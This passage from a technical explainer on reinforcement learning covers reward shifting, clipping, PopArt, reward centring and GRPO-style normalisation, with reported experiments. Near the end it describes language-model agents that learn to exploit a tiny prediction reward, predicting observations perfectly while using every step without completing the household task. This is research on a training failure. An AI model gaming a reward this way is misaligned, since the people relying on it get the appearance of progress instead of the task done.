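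The simplest fix is to leave the rewards between −1 and 0, which is also a fixed range. Another is to let the episode continue after landing and give a reward of 1 for each step on the pad. Staying on the pad then yields 100, compared with 90 for hovering. The Control Suite's positive rewards also avoid the problem, because an agent that reaches the target early keeps receiving reward.

A landing bonus also works, but it has to be large. A drone hovering very close to the pad earns almost 1 per step, or almost 100 in total, so landing needs a bonus of about 99 on top of its reward of 1. If the designer then divides all rewards by 100 to bring them back into the range, moving one metre closer changes the reward by only 0.001 per step, which may be too small a difference to learn from.

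Rescaling can also make ending an episode early too attractive. Mapping the corridor's rewards of 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 penalises every step before the goal. Walking straight to the goal then gives a return of −7.73, while falling into the pit described earlier gives −1.

#### A shift with fixed episodes

Shifting the rewards can affect learning even when all episodes have the same length. In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot to slide a puck to a target in episodes of 60 steps, using hindsight relabelling. The robot received −1 per step until the puck was at the target and 0 while it was there. Subtracting another 1 from the rewards raised the success rate. When they added 1 on more than half of the steps, chosen at random, the robot practically stopped learning.

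But the relabelled steps kept their reward of 0, so a real failure whose reward had risen from −1 to 0 had the same reward as a relabelled success. Vargas and colleagues expect that raising the relabelled rewards too would have helped. Designers who shift rewards need to do so everywhere the program calculates them.

### What clipping lost in Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network, which was trained on seven games with the same settings. Because scores differ greatly between games, every positive reward was replaced with 1 and every negative reward with −1. For whole-number rewards, this is the same as clipping to [−1, 1]. Clipping limited the size of the errors, so one learning rate worked for all seven games. However, the paper notes that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

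Clipping rewards at 1 turns a reward of 10 and a reward of 200 into the same reward. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, according to *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and a ghost can be worth 1,600. If chasing such a ghost means giving up five dots, the chase gains 1,600 points and loses 50, but after clipping it gains 1 and loses 5. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every non-zero reward is larger than 1, the agent maximises how often it scores rather than its total score.

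van Hasselt and colleagues tested what happens without clipping on 57 games. They used PopArt, which trains on the real scores and rescales the value network's targets with statistics gathered during training, a method that the next section explains. The agent with clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than dots. The PopArt agent learned to hunt them and scored higher.

PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in scores, measured relative to human play, was only 0.4 percentage points, but the mean difference was 34. Scores rose dramatically in some games and fell sharply in others. In *Time Pilot*, the PopArt agent went straight for a valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor of 0.99 was partly responsible, because it made both agents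 ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

Clipping therefore changed the task, but the new task often suited the games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy in many Atari games. That is because of how people designed those games, so it gives no reason to clip rewards elsewhere. For example, if a driving program clips a penalty of 100 for a crash and a penalty of 2 for braking hard, both become −1.

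#### Squashing the values instead

Removing the clipping without replacing it was not practical. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports that the highest possible returns range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that typical gradients differed between games by a factor of more than a million with raw scores, almost 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with PopArt.

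A later method keeps the real rewards and squashes the value estimates. It uses the function

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the inverse function well behaved. The network learns h(Q) instead of Q. To update an estimate, the program converts the network's value for the next state back into points, multiplies it by γ, adds the real reward and squashes the result:

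target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(estimate for the next state))

If ε is ignored, a value of 10 becomes 2.3 and a value of 1,600 becomes 39. Before discounting, twenty rewards of 10 still count as much as one of 200, because the program adds the rewards in game points. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this method became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari, and the agent Agent57 used it.

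Squashing can change which option the learner prefers when outcomes depend on chance, because the network learns an average of squashed values. An even chance of 200 points or none averages 6.6 after squashing, while a certain 90 points becomes 8.5. The learner would therefore choose the 90 points, even though the gamble averages 100.

### What experiments found

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest test of a pure change of scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. They trained a learner to control a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly tries random variations on its best solution so far. The search had to find a hidden string of n bits, a problem called OneMax. In each round the learner chose how many variations to try, and its reward was the number of extra correct bits minus the number of solutions tested.

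With these rewards, the learners tended to get stuck testing as few variations as possible. Nguyen and colleagues divided the rewards by n, which cannot change the best policy for a given n. With n = 100 and a version of the deep Q-network, the share of evaluated policies that came close to a strong policy known from theory rose from 5% to 29%, but the share fell to 9% in the last quarter of training. Scaling did little for PPO.

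Subtracting a constant helped more. With n = 100, the best policies needed 6.4 tests per bit with the original reward, 5.4 when 3 was subtracted at each step and 6.8 when 3 was added. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra exploration that a negative offset encourages, an effect the step penalty also had in the 60-cell corridor. The offset may also have changed which policy was best, since it favours shorter runs. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9998 without an offset gave 5.5 tests per bit, so heavy discounting was probably part of the original problem.

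#### Meta-World's two reward functions

The original Meta-World rewards could reach about 1,200 per step. A later version replaced them with the rewards between 0 and 10 described above. McLean and colleagues trained several methods with each version of the rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent for three methods that train one policy on many tasks.

| Method | 10 tasks, old rewards | 10 tasks, new rewards | 50 tasks, old rewards | 50 tasks, new rewards |
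|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

McLean and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to value networks, which can fit values more accurately when rewards have similar scales across tasks. But the new rewards also differ in shape, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from scale alone. The designers rewrote the rewards because, on some tasks, the old ones never led to a high success rate, no matter how well the learner optimised them.

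The change in rewards also distorted published comparisons. Earlier work had reported success rates of 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for Soft Modularization on the ten tasks, but MOORE had been trained on the new rewards and Soft Modularization on the old ones. When McLean and colleagues trained both methods on the new rewards, the large gap disappeared.

MAML, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with the old and new rewards. It used a simple value estimate fitted directly to each batch of data, without gradient descent. RL², which receives its past rewards as an input, did much worse with the old rewards, probably because the program did not normalise that input.

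#### The same range, different speeds

Rewards in the same range can still differ in how easy they are to learn from. Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions, with values between −1 and 1, for a small grid with a goal and a lava square. About 5,000 of them favoured the intended policy, and how quickly a Q-learner learned varied widely among these.

#### Scores in a narrow band

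Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, trained language models to improve programs that search for solutions to open mathematical problems. On one problem, the useful scores lay between about 0.90 and 0.96, so good and mediocre programs received almost the same reward. They replaced the score s of a valid program with

3 × [(s − L)/(U − L)]^α

and clipped the part in square brackets to lie between 0 and 1. An α above 1 concentrates the reward near the top of the range. For this problem, they set L = 0.91, U = 0.96 and α = 1. Scores of 0.940 and 0.945, which differ by 0.005, then give rewards of 1.8 and 2.1.

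The models learned with GRPO, which in its usual form also divides by the standard deviation of a group of responses, so stretching every reward by the same factor would make no difference. Rescaling matters here because it changed only the rewards of valid programs, while failed programs kept their fixed penalties of between −0.1 and −0.4. Suppose three valid programs score 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95, and a fourth fails and gets −0.2. Without rescaling, their normalised scores are 0.54, 0.58, 0.60 and −1.73, so the model learns little except to avoid failure. With rescaling, they are −0.54, 0.64, 1.23 and −1.33, so the weakest valid program counts as worse than average.

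Wang and colleagues compared two ranges on another problem, where lower scores are better. They ran each version three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Range | α | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.677 | 1.612 |
| Wide range | 1.4557 to 3.2 | 3 | 1.654 | 1.623 |
| Narrow range | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 | 1.641 | 1.605 |

The differences are small, and the range and α changed together. Wang and colleagues suggest that α = 3 was too aggressive for a small model whose scores stayed far from the best known value. But at a score of 1.9, typical of this model early in training, both formulas reward a slight improvement about equally, so the reason is unclear. A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, did well with the wide range and α = 3.

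### Unknown bounds and outliers

Min–max scaling needs limits that the designer may not know. Wang and colleagues recommend first running the system without training and setting the range from the scores it produces. If there is no time to tune the settings, they advise a narrow range with α = 1.

A range that is too wide squeezes the useful differences together, while clipping to a range that is too narrow removes any extra reward for improving beyond the upper limit. Wang and colleagues' limit of 0.96 was slightly below the best value then known for that problem, 0.961, so a program that broke the record would have received the same reward as one that scored 0.96. This made no difference because their best program reached only 0.947. On open problems, it is safer to set the upper limit well above the current record or not clip rewards at the top.

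Limits set from the lowest and highest observed rewards are sensitive to outliers. Suppose rewards normally lie between 0 and 10, but a faulty sensor once produces 10,000. After min–max scaling, the normal rewards lie between 0 and 0.001. Clipping rewards at, say, the 99th percentile before scaling prevents this. Clipping would be a mistake if the 10,000 were a real but rare success, because the clipped reward would do little to reinforce the behaviour that led to it.

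Leaving outliers in has a drawback too. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to output numbers from 0 to 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent worked best with a step size a tenth as large as the best one for PopArt. With larger steps, the rare target would have changed the network too much, but the smaller steps slowed learning on all the other examples.

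### Adding terms with different scales

Many rewards are sums of terms in different units. Dividing the whole sum by a constant leaves the trade-offs between the terms unchanged, but rescaling each term separately does not. Suppose a robot's reward on each step is

metres moved − 0.01 × watts used

so one metre is worth 100 watts. If the robot can move up to 2 metres and use up to 500 watts per step, a designer might divide the first term by 2 and the full energy term by its maximum of 5. One metre is now worth 0.5 and one watt costs 0.002, so a metre is worth 250 watts. The robot will use more energy, although the designer only meant to tidy up the numbers.

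Separate scaling can still be useful if the designer then sets the weights explicitly. Van Hasselt and colleagues make a similar point about networks that predict several quantities in different units, where normalisation separates the size of each quantity from its importance. For the robot, multiplying the scaled movement term by 2 and the scaled energy term by 5 restores the original trade-off. A designer without an original trade-off can decide how many watts an extra metre is worth and calculate the weights from that.

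Turning a penalty into a positive score brings back the hovering problem. If the energy term becomes 1 − watts/500, a robot that stands still earns 1 on every step, so it may never finish a task if finishing ends the episode.

Clipping the total reward can remove the effect of one of its terms. If the robot moves 2 metres, its reward is 1.5 when it uses 50 watts and 1 when it uses 100. After clipping to [−1, 1], both rewards are 1, so the robot gains nothing by using less power.

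## Normalising rewards with statistics gathered during training

Designers often don't know how large rewards will be, which makes it hard to choose a fixed range for them. The typical return also changes as the learner improves. Many programs therefore measure the average and spread of rewards during training and rescale the learning signal to match. Dividing everything by the same number changes only the size of the learning steps, but using different numbers for different tasks or questions changes how much each one counts, and therefore what the learner maximises. Subtracting an average can be harmless or can change the task, depending on what the program subtracts it from.

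### Dividing rewards by the spread of returns

Running normalisation, as many PPO programs implement it, has three steps:

1. The program keeps a discounted running total of the rewards, S ← γS + r, and resets it to zero when an episode ends.
2. It updates its estimate of σ, the standard deviation of these totals.
3. It gives the learner r/σ instead of r.

The program measures the totals rather than individual rewards because the value network has to predict returns. If rewards vary independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 1 and γ = 0.99, the totals have a standard deviation of about 7.

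Dividing rewards by σ does not change the best policy as long as σ stays constant, but σ changes during training. If it doubles, the normalised rewards halve, so every value estimate learned so far is twice as large as it should be. Any term that isn't normalised, such as a fixed bonus for random behaviour, also gains weight relative to the rewards.

When rewards are sparse, σ can change a lot during training. In the corridor with a goal reward of 1, a robot that moves at random reaches the goal on about one step in 110, so σ is about 0.095 and the normalised reward for each arrival is 10.5. Once the robot walks straight to the goal, it arrives on every tenth step. If σ reflects only recent steps, it is then 0.3, and the normalised reward falls to 3.3. Programs often clip normalised rewards, for instance to between −10 and 10, to limit early spikes. Like any other clipping, this risks changing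 the objective.

#### Subtracting the mean

These three steps do not subtract the mean reward, because doing so can remove the robot's incentive to reach the goal. In the corridor with a reward of −1 per step, the mean is −1, so subtracting it would leave a reward of 0 on every step.

Subtracting a mean from the whole return is different. Many policy-gradient programs replace the return G with

(G − μ)/(σ + ε)

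where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of returns and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the same number from every return makes the adjustments less noisy but does not change their average, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and cannot all rise together.

The running estimates can lag behind the learner. If the first 900 returns average 0 and the next 100 average 100, the overall mean is 10, far below the current level. *K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2025) replaces the running mean with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a drifting quantity from noisy measurements. Xia and Li report faster and steadier learning than with ordinary normalisation in Cart Pole and in a simulated moon landing.

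However, Xia and Li's method is a weaker form of normalisation than it appears. It divides by the filter's uncertainty about the mean. In the simpler of their two versions, this uncertainty depends only on two noise settings and not on the returns, so if all returns were 1,000 times as large, the normalised returns would be too. They chose the two settings by a search for each algorithm and task, so tuning may account for part of the improvement.

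### Rescaling value targets with PopArt

PopArt, the method that replaced reward clipping in the Atari experiments described earlier, solves the problem of outdated value estimates. It leaves the rewards as they are and normalises only the targets of the value network. The last layer produces a number g, and the program converts it into a prediction in the original units:

prediction = σg + μ

The network trains g towards (Y − μ)/σ, where Y is the target in the original units. With each new target, the program updates its statistics:

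μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ² = ν − μ²

Here ν tracks the average squared target, and β sets how quickly the program forgets old targets.

Changing μ and σ would change every prediction at once, including those that were already right. The program therefore adjusts the last layer's weights w and bias b to compensate:

new w = (old σ / new σ) × w

new b = (old σ × b + old μ − new μ) / new σ

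Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network outputs 0.4 for some state, so the prediction is 12. New data then raise μ to 20 and σ to 10. Without the adjustment, the prediction would jump to 24. The adjustment changes the output to −0.8, which keeps the prediction at 12.

van Hasselt and colleagues tested the adjustment in the experiment where one target in a thousand was far larger than the rest. Without it, the network could use the same step size as PopArt, but each large target disturbed its predictions for all the ordinary inputs. The program therefore had to update μ and σ slowly, with β = 0.0001, whereas PopArt worked best with β at about 0.3.

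They also proved that no normalised target can be larger than √((1 − β)/β), whatever the data. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100. A designer can therefore bound the errors without knowing how large the rewards will be.

Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, with ordinary gradient descent, PopArt gives exactly the same predictions as training the original network with the step size divided by σ² in every layer except the last. PopArt does not change the rewards, so the best policy stays the same.

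This is not quite true when one network learns many tasks. If the program keeps separate statistics for each task and also divides the policy's advantages by them, a task with large rewards counts no more than one with small rewards. This is usually intended, but it means the program maximises a weighted sum of the returns instead of their plain sum. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used β = 0.0003, which needed no tuning, and kept σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 to avoid numerical problems.

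#### A test at three reward scales

In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested PopArt on Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. The learner was A2C, a standard actor-critic method. Luo multiplied the rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and trained 12 learners with and without PopArt at each scale. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 is perfect.

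| Reward scale | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt fully restored learning at the largest reward scale, did slightly worse than plain A2C at the ordinary scale, and made no difference at the smallest. Disco103, a learning rule found by computer search, did learn from tiny rewards, scoring 0.83 on the same game at a scale of 0.001.

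Luo does not isolate the cause. PopArt may have normalised the value targets but left the policy's advantages in the original units. Rewards a thousandth as large would then make the advantages much smaller too, and the fixed bonus for random behaviour that A2C usually includes could outweigh them. Whatever the cause, adding PopArt to a learner does not make it insensitive to the scale of the rewards.

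### Subtracting the average reward

Some tasks never end, such as managing a queue of customers. In these tasks, a program can safely subtract the average reward from each reward, a method called reward centring. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, explain the benefit by splitting each state's value into two parts:

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + centred value of s

where r̄ is the average reward per step under the policy. The first part is the same for every state, so it says nothing about which action is better, but it can be much larger than the second.

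Their example is a cycle of three states in which one transition gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0, so the average reward is 1. With γ = 0.8, the values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. With γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, and the network has to learn an offset of 100 before it can represent differences of 1 or 2. Dividing the rewards would not help, because it shrinks the differences along with the offset. Subtracting the average from each reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, and they hardly change as γ rises further.

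The simplest way to estimate the average is to move it a little towards each new reward:

r̄ ← r̄ + β(r − r̄)

Naik and colleagues tested this in a row of seven states with an average reward of 0.25, where the learner only had to estimate values. Over 50 runs, its error fell much faster with centring than without, especially with γ = 0.99. The final error was slightly higher with centring, because the changing estimate of r̄ added noise.

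The simple estimate measures the average reward of the behaviour that produced the data. An off-policy learner wants the average under the policy it is evaluating, which may differ. An error of k in r̄ shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 an error of 0.1 brings back an offset of 10. To correct this, Naik and colleagues update r̄ with the error in the value estimate instead of r − r̄:

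δ = r − r̄ + γV(next state) − V(current state)

r̄ ← r̄ + ηαδ

Here α is the step size for the values, and η sets how fast r̄ moves in comparison.

In a task where Q-learning decided which customers to admit to a queue, centring the rewards stopped performance from falling as γ was raised towards 1. Adding a constant to every reward made ordinary learners perform much worse but did not affect centred ones. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested the corrected form with several deep learning algorithms and found that it improved or maintained the performance of each. In simulated robot tasks, it raised the average reward per step by a mean of 10.8%.

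Centring does not change the objective if the task never ends, but it acts as a step penalty if the learner can end the episode. In the corridor of 20 steps with a pit beside the start, a robot that always walks to the goal averages a reward of 0.05 per step. Subtracting 0.05 from each reward lowers the return for reaching the goal to −0.08, while the pit gives −0.05, so jumping into the pit becomes the better choice. Once the robot does so regularly, the average reward falls to zero, the penalty disappears and the goal is the better choice again. Because the task changes with the learner's behaviour, training may never settle.

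PopArt also subtracts a mean, but it adds the mean back in every prediction, so it is safe in tasks that end.

### Comparing attempts with a group or a batch

Training a language model usually involves a single reward for a whole answer, and many programs do without a value network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts. The advantage of an attempt with reward r is

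(r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Batch normalisation uses the same formula with the mean and standard deviation of all attempts at all questions in the batch.

Suppose the model attempts two questions four times each. It solves the easy one three times and the hard one once. Under batch normalisation, every correct answer has an advantage of 0.94. Under group normalisation, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 on the easy question and 1.5 on the hard one, so the model learns more from the success that was less expected. (These figures use the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, as do those below.)

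Subtracting either the batch mean or the group mean reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update. The group mean usually reduces noise more, because it accounts for the difficulty of the question. The choice of standard deviation matters more, because dividing by each group's own standard deviation changes how much each question counts, while dividing by a single one for the whole batch changes only the size of the update.

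#### The bias towards very easy and very hard questions

If an answer earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, and the model is correct with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). The update for a question is then proportional to

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The division changes the learner's objective from the average of p over all questions to the average of 2 × arcsin(√p), which rises most steeply where p is near 0 or 1. Raising a question's success rate from 1% to 2% therefore increases the new objective far more than raising it from 50% to 51%.

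Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), a variant proposed in 2025, was meant to remove this difficulty bias and one other bias. It subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

With groups of ordinary size, the bias is modest for rewards of 0 and 1. In a group of eight with mixed results, the standard deviation ranges from 0.35, when one attempt succeeds, to 0.53, when four do. Compared with Dr. GRPO, dividing by it therefore increases one such group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most about 1.5. Groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail have no effect, because every advantage is zero. If rewards can take any value, this factor has no upper limit. Two attempts with rewards of 0 and 0.001 have the same normalised advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 1.

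#### The bias from answer length

The other bias arises because GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.005 in an answer of 200 tokens and −0.0005 in one of 2,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and among correct answers it favours short ones.

Dr. GRPO removes this bias by dividing every answer's loss by the same constant. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has equal weight.

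Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared weighting all tokens equally with weighting all answers equally on mathematics problems. With an 8-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained, equal token weights led to faster learning and higher accuracy. With a version of this model that had been trained further, equal answer weights did better on most datasets. Removing the bias therefore did not always improve the model.

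### Normalising each reward separately

Language models often train on several rewards at once. GRPO adds them up and normalises the total, which can discard information. Liu and colleagues give an example with two attempts at a question and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first attempt earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are (0, 1). If the second attempt earns both rewards, they are (0, 2). GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases:

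(0, 1): mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.71, advantages −0.71 and 0.71

(0, 2): mean 1, standard deviation 1.41, advantages −0.71 and 0.71

The model therefore learns no more from an answer that meets both aims than from one that meets only one.

GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues also used in the length-penalty experiments, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A = A₁ + A₂ + …

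where A₁ is the normalised advantage for the first reward, and so on. For (0, 1) the result is still −0.71 and 0.71, but for (0, 2) it is −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then normalises these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Without this last step, training occasionally failed to converge.

GDPO does not recover all the lost information. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three attempts in which the first two earn only one of the rewards and the third earns only the other. All totals are 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. They present this as a case that GDPO can distinguish, and the advantages for each reward are not zero. But with equal weights, the advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel when summed. The model would learn to prefer one reward over the other only if the weights were unequal.

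GDPO also changes what a designer's numbers mean. Multiplying one reward by ten before normalisation has no effect, because its standard deviation grows tenfold too. A designer who wants one reward to count for more has to put a weight on its advantage instead:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

#### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, where a model has to choose a program to run and supply the right inputs. One reward was 1 if the output followed a required format and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3 and measured how closely the chosen tools, input names and input values matched the correct ones. They trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four attempts per example, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives average results on a public benchmark for tool calling.

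| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| with GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| with GRPO, no standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| with GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| with GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| with GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO, but its lead is small compared with the gain from training with either method. Neither method helped much with multi-turn tasks, where accuracy stayed below 5% for both models. In a coding experiment with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO's answers exceeded the length limit less often and its programs had slightly fewer errors.

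### Should the standard deviation stay?

In the tool-calling experiment, the model trained using GRPO without the standard deviation learned to choose tools about as well as the model trained with it, but never produced a correctly formatted output. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the standard deviation can make training unstable.

A simpler explanation may be that the two rewards have different ranges. Suppose one attempt in four has the right format and all four choose tools equally well. If advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation, the good attempt's advantage is 0.75. If instead one attempt scores 3 for its tools and the others score −3, its advantage is 4.5, so tool choice has six times the influence of format. Dividing makes both advantages 1.5, which gives a strong training signal for format whenever the attempts differ only in format. If this is right,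 giving the format reward a larger weight could also have fixed the problem.

Liu, Liu and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics problems. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy or hard problems, with eight attempts at each, and tested them on six benchmarks. Removing the standard deviation made training more stable and effective on easy problems but made little difference on hard ones.

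Their explanation is that a model soon solves almost all the easy problems, so the rewards become nearly identical and their standard deviation very small. If 98% of answers in a batch are correct, the standard deviation is 0.14, and dividing by it multiplies the advantages by about seven, compared with two when 50% are correct. The experiment removed the division by the standard deviation from batch-level normalisation, so it is mainly evidence that the updates can become too large. It does not test how much harm comes from weighting questions unequally.

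The next experiment subtracted the group mean from each reward and divided the result by the standard deviation of either the group or the batch. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better with both sizes of model. This method keeps the less noisy baseline, and it avoids the difficulty bias because it divides the rewards for all questions by the same number. It can still enlarge the updates when almost every answer in the batch is right.

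The two sets of results are compatible, because whether to amplify small differences depends on what causes them. In the mathematics experiments, the model had a single reward for correctness, and small differences between attempts mattered little. In the tool-calling experiment, the smaller differences came from a reward that the designers cared about, and the division kept other rewards from outweighing it.

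### When every attempt fails

The danger is greatest when the attempts in a group differ only in a tiny shaping reward. Wang (2026) studied this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, using language models that act in text-based worlds, mainly ALFWorld. An ALFWorld agent has up to 50 steps to carry out a household task and receives 10 for success and 0 for failure. This reward is sparse, and all four attempts at a task often fail.

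Wang added a reward for predicting the next observation. At each step, the model stated where it would be and what it would find there, and a program scored this prediction between 0 and 1. If Φ is the score, the shaping reward was

λ × (Φ at this step − Φ at the previous step)

with λ = 0.1. Over an episode, these rewards add up to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. The formula looks like potential-based shaping, but the score depends on the model's own predictions and not only on the state, so the guarantee about the best policy does not apply.

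Normalisation removes the protection that the small coefficient seems to offer. Let sᵢ be the total change in prediction score during attempt i, before multiplying by λ. If all attempts fail and nothing else differs between them, the advantage of attempt i is

λ(sᵢ − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

Normalisation cancels λ when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose four failed attempts collect shaping rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their normalised advantages are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, and would be the same if λ were a hundred times smaller. The only success in a group of four would have an advantage of about 1.5, so the best prediction among four failures receives nearly as much reinforcement as completing the task.

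Wang's program amplified the bonus even more. It treated each step as a separate example and normalised over all the steps in a group, up to about 200. In a pool that large, a rare value can lie up to 14 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1.5 among four attempts. In groups where every attempt had failed, Wang measured positive and negative advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9.

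#### The collapse

The models had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters, and each run lasted 150 training steps. With the prediction reward, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 34% by step 25, but then declined and was failing every test episode by step 85. The other two models' success rates also fell to zero. The collapsed agents predicted the next observation perfectly and used all 50 steps of an episode without completing the task. Wang compares this behaviour to the "dark room" puzzle in philosophy, which asks why a creature that tries to avoid surprise does not stay in a room where nothing happens.

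Each failure made further failures more likely. The update favoured predictable situations, so the agent explored less and succeeded less often. More groups then consisted entirely of failures, and in those groups the update mainly rewarded prediction.

Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help. The amplified advantages stayed about as large, and success ended at 0% or 1% in every case, as the algebra predicts. Agents also lost 0.1 for invalid actions, so the cancellation would fail if λ were so small that this penalty, rather than the prediction reward, caused most of the differences within a group.

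Wang changed one part of the training at a time to find the cause. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, first averaged over the last six checks during training, then in a separate test of 140 games.

| Training | End of training | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward, ordinary GRPO | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, ordinary GRPO | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
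| No prediction reward, no standard deviation | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, groups of failures left out | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward normalised separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |

Removing only the division by the standard deviation raised the success rate from 1.0% to 51.6%, which is strong evidence that the division was necessary for the collapse. The prediction reward was still not useful after this change, since the model did at least as well without that reward.

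Dropping groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but it discarded 23% to 77% of the data at each step. Normalising the prediction reward separately, much as GDPO does, and limiting its contribution avoided the fall to zero, but the model still performed well below one trained with ordinary GRPO. Separate normalisation also enlarges small differences, so it does not fix a shaping reward that the model can exploit.

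Whether the policy could exploit the reward also mattered. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of similar spread, success fell to 23.4% but not to zero. Random numbers add noise, but no policy can learn to increase them.

#### Prevention and recovery

Preventing a collapse worked better than trying to reverse one. Switching off the division 70 steps after a collapse brought no recovery in any of 11 later checks. Reducing λ slowly to zero during training did not help either. The decline began when λ was still about 0.068, and the model did not recover in the last 30 or so steps, when λ was practically zero. Reducing λ faster, so that it reached zero during the early period of improvement, did work, and that model finished at 40.1%.

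Three other ways of calculating advantages avoided the collapse with the same prediction reward: PPO with a value network, a method that uses group averages without dividing by the deviation, and one that normalises over the whole batch. Training still collapsed with a method that groups individual steps and divides by each group's deviation. The collapse therefore seems to come from dividing by the spread within a small set of comparable attempts, not from normalisation in general.

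*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) proposes a filter that would also guard against this. At each step, it ranks the questions by the variance of their rewards and trains only on the top ones, taking enough to make up a chosen share of the total variance. In the example above, the four failures have a variance of about 0.0007, while a group with one success worth 10 has a variance of 25, so the filter would drop the failures. The paper's own reason for the filter is that questions with little variance carry little information about the task, while penalties that keep the model close to its starting point or preserve randomness still apply at full strength. The filter improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

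#### How far the result extends

The collapse itself is well supported, as it occurred in all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and ordinary GRPO. These runs covered ALFWorld and an online shopping task, three model sizes, three values of λ and three group sizes. In the smaller version of the shopping task, adding the prediction reward reduced success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and success recovered to 59.4% when Wang removed the standard deviation.

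The evidence for the remedies is weaker, because most of the comparisons, including the recovery to 51.6%, come from a single run each. Ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward ended training at 49.5%, 39.1% and 51.6% in three runs, so a gap of ten points between two methods may be chance. The fall to zero and the recovery from it are much larger. Wang used one family of models, one agent program and one kind of prediction reward, and trained for a quarter of the usual budget. The cancellation of λ follows from the algebra and applies to any small reward under group normalisation, but the damage it does depends on how often all attempts fail and on whether the model can raise the small reward without doing the task.

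## Final-answer and step-by-step rewards for language models

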